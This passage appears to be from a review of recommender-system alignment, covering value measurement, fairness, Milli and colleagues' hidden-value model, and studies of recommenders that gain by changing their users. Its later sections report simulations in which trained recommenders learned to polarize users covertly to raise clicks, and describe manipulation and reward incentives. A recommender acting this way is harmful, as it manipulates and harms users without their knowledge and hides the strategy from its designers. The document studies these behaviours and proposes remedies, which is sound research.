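Their main example of how a company could act on a value is a news service that wants readers to understand several political points of view. Showing a wider range of articles will help only if readers now see too narrow a range and if seeing more makes them more tolerant. The evidence for both is mixed, so the team starts by looking for ways the change could fail, such as some readers hardening their own views in response to opposing ones.

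The team then needs a way to measure the constructive disagreement it wants. It might ask human raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" It trains a model on their answers to predict ratings for sets of articles that no rater has seen.

The team could show related articles from other viewpoints under each story, or it could change the ranking. Ranking for diversity is difficult because diversity is a property of a set of articles rather than of each article. A service can score 500 candidate articles individually with 500 calculations, but they form about 2.5 × 10²⁰ different sets of ten. That is too many to score, so engineers would need shortcuts.

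The company then tests the change on a small share of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company have to negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If they keep the change, the company sets a guardrail, a limit on how far any later change may lower diversity, so that another team doesn't undo the work by accident. It then keeps checking the effects. Surveys can track affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other), since the diversity score is only a stand-in for the goal of tolerance.

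The example is a believable picture of how large companies work, and it draws on several authors' experience at them. But it begins after somebody has decided to favour diversity, and product teams usually choose how to measure it as well. The complaint in *What are you optimizing for?* about designers' own moral views therefore fully applies to it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the people a feed affects have no agreed way to decide which values come first, and they list this among the field's major open problems.

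### Measurement and design

Companies can measure values through user behaviour, surveys or paid raters. Behavioural data is plentiful, but it misleads in ways that differ between groups. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats dwell time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. With surveys, companies can ask users directly about what they want to know, as Facebook has done by asking whether particular posts were worth their time, but only a tiny share of users answer.

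Some companies therefore train a model to predict how each user would answer the survey, and they use the prediction in ranking. Suppose post B scores 0.64 because it will probably draw angry replies, and post A scores 0.20. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user would call B worth her time and a 60% chance for A. If the company gives that answer the same weight as one like, A ranks first, 0.80 to 0.74. If it gives the answer 0.8 times the weight of a like, B ranks first, 0.72 to 0.68. The survey gives the company better evidence about the user, but someone still has to decide how much weight that evidence gets.

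Stray and colleagues call predicting users' survey answers a promising way to rely less on behaviour. They note that companies already use this method but that there is almost no public research on it. The predictions are also proxies, and a company that never checks them against new survey answers may not notice when they become inaccurate.

Designers can also look at what a person sees over weeks instead of one item at a time. Suppose 99 users get 1% diet videos and one user gets 90%. The average is under 2%, which looks harmless. Singh and others proposed training a recommender to reduce this kind of exposure among the worst-affected users, and in their tests both the worst cases and the average improved. Long-horizon systems could plan for a person's well-being as they now plan for engagement, if well-being could be measured easily enough. People may take three to six months to adapt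 fully to a change in their recommendations, so these systems would learn slowly.

User controls have a poor record, which is a problem for the 2020 paper's idea of systems that learn values interactively. Most controls are never used by more than a few percent of users. In one experiment, people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls worked at random. In another, people could change how diverse their feeds were, but the diversity they perceived was unrelated to the actual diversity. Stray and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from things people do anyway. For instance, a "respect" button would let users send a friendly signal to someone they disagree with, and would also give the ranker information that a like doesn't.

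None of these techniques settles conflicts between people. Social choice theory, from economics, offers ways to combine everyone's preferences into one score, but somebody must first decide whose preferences count and which rights no vote can override. Stray and colleagues conclude that no method of ethics is entirely bottom-up or value-neutral.

### Policy options

Lawmakers can require companies to assess risks or to build values in from the start. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes the first approach, requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year whether they spread illegal content, harm fundamental rights or damage things like public health and elections, and to reduce any harm they find. The assessments don't cover benefits that a feed could provide but doesn't, and they mostly apply to systems that companies have already built. A German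 law comes closer to building values in, because it sets requirements for content diversity.

Stray and colleagues show how legal language fails to fit the software. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but a real system has hundreds of interacting parts that engineers adjust constantly, and it isn't clear which are the main ones. The act also requires an option that doesn't use profiling. A strict reading might rule out even a chronological feed, because the feed has to know whom the user follows.

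"Amplification", a common term in proposed laws, is worse. One definition compares a type of content's share of people's feeds with its share of all posts on the platform. If 10 of 1,000 posts are spam and spam fills 2% of feeds, the platform amplifies spam twofold. If spammers then add 90 posts, spam makes up about 9% of all posts, and if it rises to 5% of feeds, amplification falls to about a half. By this measure the platform has improved, although spam's share of feeds is two and a half times as large.

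Stray and colleagues also describe a proposal for companies to publish a log of ranking changes that gives the purpose of each change and the evidence for it. A few civil society groups had already pressed platforms for such logs.

### What the projects led to

The programme produced a vocabulary, a list of values and a good description of industry practice, but no ranker of its own on any platform. Both papers describe changes that companies had made for their own reasons, and neither reports one made because of the programme. Facebook's 2018 move toward "meaningful social interactions", for example, came before either paper. The company employees among the authors may have taken ideas back to work, but there is no public record of it.

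Stray and Thorburn continued their work, and the audience gradually shifted toward companies and lawmakers. Stray and Hadfield made the case in *WIRED* with *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (2023). For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Hendrix interviewed Stray about an eight-hour working session with staff from seven major platforms, which led to another paper. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tested alternative rankings on real people's feeds.

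Stray, Thorburn and Narayanan were also among the experts behind the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), which addresses policymakers and companies. The accompanying summary for US policymakers (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) blames the maximization of short-term engagement but warns that chronological feeds and blanket bans on personalization can reward spammers.

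## The fairness case: unequal effects and the measurement of value

Fairness researchers have studied recommenders mainly because a feed can serve its average user well and still treat some people badly. A recommender affects which musicians get heard and which sellers get customers, and it may work better for some users than for others. The classifiers that companies attach to it also misread some people's speech more often than others'.

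### Providers and consumers

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) sorts these problems by who bears them. Provider-side fairness concerns the people who supply the items, such as musicians and sellers, and consumer-side fairness concerns the people who receive the recommendations. Other researchers call these item fairness and user fairness (*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, 2026).

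Suppose an online market for handmade goods has 1,000 shoppers a day, and two potters, Ana and Ben, sell almost identical mugs. The market's recommender system predicts that 5.1% of shoppers would buy Ana's mug and 5.0% would buy Ben's, so it always lists Ana's first. If each shopper gives the first mug one unit of attention and the second half a unit, Ana receives 1,000 units a day and Ben receives 500. A tiny difference in predicted appeal gives Ana twice as much exposure as Ben. If the market alternated which mug came first, each potter would get 750 units and shoppers would lose almost nothing.

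The same market might also fail some shoppers. Say 900 of them search in English and find something they want 60% of the time, while 100 search in Spanish and succeed 30% of the time. The average is 57%. Engineers who watch only the average have little reason to fix Spanish search, because raising the English success rate by one point helps the average as much as raising the Spanish rate by nine. If the Spanish speakers give up and leave, the average rises to 60%, though search hasn't improved for anyone. Ekstrand and colleagues warn of this effect and cite simulations in which optimizing for the average produced it.

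The remedies differ because attention is scarce, so Ben can gain exposure only if Ana loses some, while Spanish search can improve without anyone losing anything. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore advise caution about algorithms that simply shrink the gap between groups of users, since making English search worse would also shrink it. They suggest finding out which searches fail and assigning engineers to those.

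Mehrotra and others found in 2017 that a search engine satisfied older users better than younger ones. The gap almost disappeared when they compared only searches of similar type and difficulty, so younger users were apparently less satisfied because their searches were harder. This doesn't excuse the gap, but it suggests that the company could narrow it by improving results for harder searches.

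Some gaps don't show up in satisfaction figures. In a 2019 study of Facebook's advertising system, Ali and others found that the system's relevance estimates and the ad market skewed the audience for job advertisements, even when the employer wanted people of all genders to see them. If a system shows a woman only lower-paid jobs, she may click on them as often as a man clicks on better-paid ones. Judged by clicks, the system would then appear to serve both of them equally well.

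### Who gets exposure

Good evidence of unequal exposure is hard to get because posts differ in quality. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided this problem by comparing identical text posted by different people at about the same time. They studied Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed for others to use. In 33% of nearly 65,000 matched sets, a feed's top 50 included one copy and left out another.

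The author's history on that feed seemed to matter a lot. When a newcomer's copy competed with one from an author the feed had listed before, the newcomer's ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time. Bluesky has a marketplace of feeds and its newcomers still struggle, which is a problem for the idea, raised at the Partnership on AI's 2020 workshop, that such a marketplace would help.

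But discrimination law doesn't protect newcomers as a group, and the feeds' makers may have had decent reasons for preferring familiar accounts. Wang and Singhal couldn't see the feeds' code. Many of the duplicates were headlines, hashtags and greetings, often from paired accounts, so the result may not hold for original writing.

Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulated a remedy in which the system introduces new items through ordered pairwise comparisons. In the simulations, this greatly raised the chance of fair outcomes for creators and kept users satisfied. It worked best early in a platform's life and less well the more biased the existing data was, so it may help less on platforms that have run for fifteen years.

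It is also unclear what a fair share would be. Ekstrand and colleagues report a study of Spotify in which men dominated both the recommender's picks and the listeners' own. A fair share for women could be half the recommendations, their share of all musicians, or their share of the musicians who suit a given listener. Another proposal, calibrated fairness, bases the target on the listener's own history. If 90% of the music she has played is by men, a playlist with 90% of its music by men counts as fair.

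### Classifiers that misread dialects

The routine that Stray and colleagues called values engineering depends on classifiers. A feed that uses a classifier to demote insults also demotes posts wrongly classified as insults, and these errors affect some groups more than others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. With every set, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

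Part of the problem lies with the people who label the examples. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, summarize a 2019 study by Sap and others in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human labellers were significantly less likely to call these tweets offensive when told their likely dialect. Sabadin and colleagues also cite work in which a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it misclassified friendly mockery as hostility.

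These results are old for this field, but later systems still have the problem. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found bias against African American English in most of the tools they tested. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. Two of that study's three authors work for a vendor, Tuteliq, though they used public test cases that others can rerun.

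Sabadin and colleagues also point out that if a company makes its classifier less sensitive so that it flags fewer harmless posts in some dialect, the classifier will miss more of the abuse aimed at people who speak that dialect.

### Concepts and their measures

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a general explanation of harms like these. Nobody can observe a person's health needs or a teacher's skill directly, so people infer them from things they can observe, and the inference depends on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between a concept and its measure.

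Their best example comes from American health care, where models choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Many of these models predict how much a patient's care will cost and use that as a measure of need. Of two equally ill patients, one might have a doctor nearby and run up $10,000 in bills in a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and runs up $6,000. A programme that admits everyone above $8,000 would reject the second patient because she has already had too little care. Obermeyer and others found that Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

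More cost data wouldn't have exposed this problem, since the model might predict costs very well and still have it. Jacobs and Wallach want computer scientists to use the tests that social scientists apply to their measures. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it's hard to believe his teaching changed that much. A measure is valid if it captures the right thing, which is harder to establish. Two measures can agree because they share a flaw, as when two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending both treat arrests as crimes. For the same reason, a feed that raises clicks, likes and watch time together may not be raising value.

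The safety argument about proxies is similar, but the harm arises differently. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete objective does damage only when a system optimizes it too far, whereas the patient with the $6,000 bill is worse off from the start, even under weak optimization. Their model also includes only one person, so it cannot represent an error that falls mostly on one group.

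Fairness also has rival measures. Jacobs and Wallach think that disputes over the right formula for fairness are disputes over what fairness means. For example, people may disagree about whether women musicians should get half of all recommendations or a share that matches each listener's habits. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate the meaning openly, because those affected can't easily follow a mathematical argument.

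### Value as a hidden variable

Jacobs and Wallach presented their paper at the FAccT conference in March 2021. At the same conference, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applied the language of measurement to a recommender. Smitha Milli, of Berkeley, was an intern at Twitter when she did the work, Luca Belli worked there, and Moritz Hardt, also of Berkeley, was a paid consultant there, so they could use data that outsiders couldn't get.

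They represent value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. Twitter can see clicks and replies but never V. Instead of choosing how many points a reply is worth, they want to estimate

P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that the user values the item, given everything she did with it. A platform could then optimize this probability in place of the usual weighted sum.

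To estimate it, Milli and colleagues need at least one behaviour, which they call the anchor, whose connection with value they are willing to assume. They used Twitter's "See less often" option, assuming that users never click it on a tweet they value.

Here is how one button can reveal the value of a reply. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, users value half of them, and 50 of the 1,000 (5%) get a "See less often" click. All 50 clicks must fall on the 500 unvalued notifications, so 10% of unvalued notifications get one. Now look only at the 200 notifications that people replied to, and suppose 2 of them (1%) got the click. If unvalued notifications get it 10% of the time, those 2 clicks imply 20 unvalued notifications. The other 180, or 90%, were valued. In general,

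share valued = 1 − (click rate among items with the behaviour) ÷ (click rate among unvalued items)

Milli and colleagues prove that a more general version of this calculation has a unique answer if the anchor meets three conditions:

- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of an anchor click differs between valued and unvalued items. If people clicked "See less often" at random, the clicks would carry no information.
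- The anchor click doesn't affect any other behaviour. This is reasonable for something people usually do last.
- Once a user has clicked the anchor, the behaviours that led up to the click give no further information about value. So "See less often" means the same thing whether or not she opened the tweet first.

The last condition follows automatically in this case, because if users never click "See less often" on tweets they value, they also never click it on those tweets after opening them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "never". Some people probably do click "See less often" on tweets they liked, for instance because a friend posts too much.

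They also had to assume what share of items users value overall, and chose half. If the true share in the example were 20%, users would value 84% of the notifications with replies. Milli and colleagues argue that this assumption matters little because it only rescales the results. That is fine for ranking, but their numbers don't measure how many tweets people valued.

### Three days of notifications

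Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of interactions with the notifications that Twitter's algorithms send, which cover millions of users. They tried three versions. The simplest assumes that, once we know whether a user values a tweet, her behaviours are unrelated to each other. The middle version adds the fact that some actions require others, since nobody can reply to a tweet without first reaching it. The full version also lets people be more likely to click "See less often" after opening the notification. Here are the estimated probabilities that a user values a tweet, given a single behaviour:

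| Behaviour | Simplest model | Middle model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off notifications (opt-out) | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking on the notification in the app | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Liking | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

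Probabilities can't be negative, so Milli and colleagues replace the negative figures with 0, which makes the full model's figure for opting out 0. A negative figure means that the model's assumptions are false. In the example, if people who did something clicked "See less often" 12% of the time, the formula would give −20% as the share of items that were valued.

The simplest model is almost useless. Its figures imply that people who replied clicked "See less often" about 1.3 times as often as the average, and people who opted out clicked it about 200 times as often. The higher rate among people who replied is surprising if replies are a sign of value, but people ignore many notifications completely, and those who do anything with a notification have more chances to click the button.

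The middle model avoids most of the negative numbers but still wrongly treats a click or a watched video as evidence that the user did *not* value the tweet, since the figures are below the starting assumption of 0.5. Milli and colleagues found that users often open a notification before rejecting it, presumably to learn what it is.

The full model corrects for this using an estimate of how often people open notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users open 28% of random notifications and 40% of chosen ones. Then they also open 28% of the chosen ones they don't value, and must open 52% of those they do value, since the average of 28 and 52 is 40. Out of 1,000 chosen notifications, they open 140 of the 500 they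 don't value and 260 of the 500 they do, so they value 65% of the ones they open.

Suppose 28 of these 400 opened notifications get a "See less often" click, which is 7%. The earlier calculation would divide 7% by 10% and give 70% as the share of opened notifications that were unvalued. But all 28 clicks come from the 140 unvalued notifications, a rate of 20%. Dividing 7% by 20% gives the correct share, 35%. The same correction raises the figure for replies from 90% to 95%.

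This step can also bring engagement back into the measure of value. Milli and colleagues warn that if the algorithm had learned to maximize clicks, people would click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value, and the comparison with random notifications would count those extra clicks as a sign of value. They call the method a heuristic that gives a rough estimate.

The full model captures some distinctions that a weighted sum would miss. When someone spends a long time in the app after opening a notification, the probability of value is 0.906 if she opened it from the phone's home screen, but only 0.641 if she clicked on it inside the app.

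### What the Twitter model leaves open

Milli and colleagues note that people sometimes reply in anger, yet their model gives replies a score of 0.932. Angry replies to notifications may have been rare. Another possibility is that people who reply angrily seldom click "See less often", perhaps because they enjoy the fight or don't think of the button, so the model counts them as satisfied. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the model defines value partly by the button. Quoting gets a perfect score even though people often quote tweets to mock them, probably because hardly anyone both quoted a tweet and clicked "See less often".

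Testing handbooks list five kinds of evidence for validity. Milli and colleagues checked one of them, whether the model's parts relate to each other as theory predicts. For instance, a like should be stronger evidence of value than a click, and in their model it is. But this test is fairly weak here because they added the links from opening a notification to "See less often" after the middle model had given unreasonable answers, so they had selected the full model partly for giving reasonable ones.

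The other kinds of evidence would come from outside the model, or from asking whether Twitter records enough kinds of behaviour to capture value. Researchers could interview users about why they like or reply to tweets, check the estimates against surveys, and watch whether more people complain or leave once a platform optimizes the new measure. Milli and colleagues describe these checks but report no results from them and no outcomes for users. They leave out engagement figures on purpose, because a measure of value that differs from engagement shouldn't be judged by engagement. Milli's later audit of Twitter's feed did ask users what they thought of the tweets they saw.

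The study covers only notifications, and most users got less than one a day. A person scrolling past 200 posts may use "See less often" quite differently, or not at all.

The paper also contains surprisingly little on fairness for one presented at a fairness conference. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether measured value varies with the race or sex of a tweet's author, but they report no such check. The anchor may also be less reliable for some groups than for others, just as dwell time is less reliable for slow readers. If older users rarely find the "See less often" button, a model anchored on it will overestimate how much they value what they are shown.

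### Later work on the method

Other researchers seem to have cited the anchor method more than they have adopted it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which separates what enriches people from what merely tempts them, describes anchors as one way to estimate value but uses its own estimator. It also reports that Milli and others later got better estimates of value by giving more weight to the behaviours that best indicate it. This approach is simpler, and a platform could adopt it without replacing its formula.

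*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) applies the broader idea of treating value as hidden to YouTube Shorts. Its model treats watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as noisy measurements of what a viewer prefers, with no single anchor. Thirty seconds may be the whole of one video and a quarter of another, so the model first estimates how much of the behaviour is predictable from the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session. It then divides the rest into how much the viewer watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative.

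The ranking score leaves out how actively the viewer responded, because a strong response could be hostile. Chang and colleagues trained the model three times from scratch and got the same ordering of its parts each time, which is evidence of reliability in Jacobs and Wallach's sense.

In live tests, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. This result suggests that a hidden-value model can work in a real ranker, and Milli and colleagues didn't report an outcome of this kind. But Google chose both the model and the measure of enjoyment, and the measure needs validating too.

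## Why a recommender may gain by changing its users

A model of hidden value estimates preferences that it assumes each viewer already has, but a recommender can also change those preferences. If some people are easier to engage than others, a system scored on future engagement can raise its score by making people easier to engage, whether or not its designers thought of this. Russell's claim that feeds make their users more predictable is a version of this argument. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes his claim, calls it bold and asks what supports it.

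The mechanism has four parts:

1. What people see today affects what they will click on later.
2. Some tastes produce more clicks than others.
3. The system's score includes the later clicks.
4. Training tries many ways of choosing items and keeps the ones that score best.

If all four conditions hold, a recommendation policy that shifts users toward tastes that produce more clicks will score well. Training will tend to keep that policy, and the engineers may never learn why it scored well.

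For example, suppose a woman clicks on 50% of gardening videos, however many she sees. She clicks on only 30% of videos about how her city council has betrayed its residents, but each one she sees raises that chance by 10 points, up to 90%. A myopic ranker shows her gardening every time, because 50% beats 30%, and gets 5 clicks from ten videos. A long-horizon recommender that plans ten videos ahead gets 6.9 clicks by showing her nothing but council videos. It loses clicks on the first two, breaks even on the third and gains from then on. (The plan pays off only if the system looks at least six videos ahead.)

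Now suppose she clicks on 60% of the council videos from the start. The myopic ranker picks them too, and her click rate still rises to 90%. This is a feedback loop, in which the ranker shows her what she clicks on and she then clicks on more of it. But the myopic ranker had no incentive to change her. If the videos had no effect on her taste, it would have shown her the same ones, whereas the long-horizon recommender in the first case would have switched to gardening. Popular ideas such as filter bubbles and rabbit holes are based on feedback loops, although Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for these ideas mixed in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*.

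A myopic recommender can harm users without changing them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day and optimizes only for whether the user finishes it. The users have fixed tastes and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the recommender had information about both, users finished about 77% of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. When it instead always picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished only 46% but ended up better off.

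### Auto-induced distributional shift

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A recommender's inputs are its users, and it can change which people use it or what they want.

Suppose a news site has 50 partisan readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 50 moderates, whose clicks it predicts correctly 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If inflammatory stories drive away 40 of the moderates, accuracy rises to 83%. If the stories instead turn those 40 moderates into partisans, accuracy rises to 86%. In both cases, the site is no better at predicting either kind of reader. The company would probably notice the readers who left, because traffic would fall, but the conversions would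 look like a success.

Krueger and colleagues don't think such shifts are always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own inputs by making near-collisions rarer. They worry about systems that improve their scores through shifts nobody wanted. They also distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a system can act on it. Any recommender has an incentive to make the woman angrier at her council, since angrier users would click more. But the incentive is hidden from a myopic ranker, because later clicks are never credited to its earlier choices.

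To find out when a hidden incentive comes into the open, they built what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. In one, a program plays a game against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues told each program to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. They count defecting as a pass because a program that cooperates is giving up current reward to earn more later, which it isn't supposed to do.

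Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The objective still didn't count later rewards, but the selection step favored programs whose earlier choices had raised them. Suppose two programs both defect in the round that decides which one survives. The one that cooperated in the previous round gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5, so the selection step copies the one that cooperated.

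The programs sometimes cooperated even when selection took place every round. Krueger and colleagues suspect a different cause: a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with good scores.

Companies select among rankers as well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that repeatedly retraining and tuning a short-term system might push it toward long-term strategies that raise profits. If engineers compare two rankers for three months and keep the one with more active users at the end, they are selecting for long-run effects, even if each ranker predicts only the next click.

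Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Population-based training caused more change in interests than ordinary training only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and it caused less change below that. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can gain by changing its users. Interests drift in this simulation by design, so it shows only that the training method can speed up the drift.

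Their remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment every round, so another program benefits from any investment. In the unit tests this reduced cooperation to nearly ordinary levels, though programs in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become different over time, so a good choice for one audience is bad for the next. A platform that rotated rankers among groups of real users would probably have the same problem.

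### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to maximize reward over many steps. They used a causal influence diagram, in which points represent the system's decisions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows show which of these affect others.

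Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's recorded clicks, and the clicks affect the reward, leaves out the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a point for the user's interests, and an arrow to it from each recommendation, because what people read can change their interests.

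The new diagram adds a second route to the reward, in which a recommendation can change the user's interests and so lead to later clicks that raise the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system can get more reward by this route. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's interests. By this test, the long-horizon recommender that showed the woman council videos was tampering, but the myopic ranker that showed them because she already liked them was not.

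In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever left-wing users see a right-wing post, they tend to become more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%, and the same holds in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which seeing opposing views often made people more polarized, though they acknowledge that their version is much simplified.

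A system could gain clicks from this. Suppose each right-wing post makes a left-wing user 10% more likely to click on left-wing posts, so that his chance rises from 40% to 44% after the first one. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks if his chance stayed at 40%. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

The trained recommender learned a strategy like this. It showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the session, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and for the rest of the session mostly left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists can't be polarized in the simulation, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. The pattern also held for users whose starting preferences hadn't appeared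 in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though it had little advantage. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a company might lose little by ruling such strategies out. But the comparison isn't clean, because the rule polarized users a little by accident. About three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side.

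A company might try to prevent tampering by building a fixed model of each user's tastes and rewarding the system for the engagement that model predicts. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that people also change on their own. If a user develops an interest in politics, a system with an outdated model of her would keep showing her too little political content.

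### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more flexible version of this idea. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, because nobody can list which beliefs a feed ought to encourage. They therefore remove any reward the system could get by changing beliefs, rather than rewarding good changes.

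Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary system pushes him into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues score each action as if the person stays where he would otherwise have been. Pushing him then gains nothing, because the calculation still treats him as blocking the path, so the robot goes the long way. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

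A path-specific objective cuts the causal path that runs from the system's action through the delicate part to the reward, and leaves the other paths alone. For the woman with the gardening videos, the system would plan as if her taste stayed at today's level. It would expect 3 clicks from ten council videos and 5 from ten gardening videos, so it would choose gardening. If she took up local politics on her own and began clicking on 60% of council videos, the system would use the new figure.

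That is also the method's weakness, because the system can still change her without any incentive to do so. Once she is at 60%, it shows her council videos, and they take her to 90%. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also say this could fail if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook also radicalizes him.

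They reran the Krueger simulation with three versions of their method, which differ in how they estimate what users' interests would otherwise have been. All three slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped the drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it made the recommender more accurate.

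Using the method on a real platform would be much harder. The company would need to know how a person's tastes would have developed otherwise, which is a research problem, and no experiment can fully settle the answer beyond a single step. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the platform, since they thought it was fine to build loyalty through good service. But a man who watches videos past midnight every night also counts as loyal, and the system would still have a reason to keep him watching.

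### What counts as manipulation

Not every profitable change in a person is manipulation. Software that orders maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what they believe about maths, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it would be useless otherwise. They describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward the system gets in training.
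- Intent: the influence belongs to a systematic pattern that serves some objective, and isn't an accident. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: she is worse off than she would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, but they think it probably has to be covert. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on chatbots, similarly says that persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously weighs, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional weak points.

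A documentary about factory farming tries to change what its viewers think and eat. They know this when they press play, so the film persuades rather than manipulates them, even if its pictures upset them more than any statistic would. Carroll and colleagues similarly doubt that graphic anti-smoking images are clearly manipulative. But suppose a recommender shows the film because people who watch it tend to spend the next month watching angry videos about farmers. The viewer doesn't know that this is why she was shown the film, so the recommendation could be manipulative even though the film isn't.

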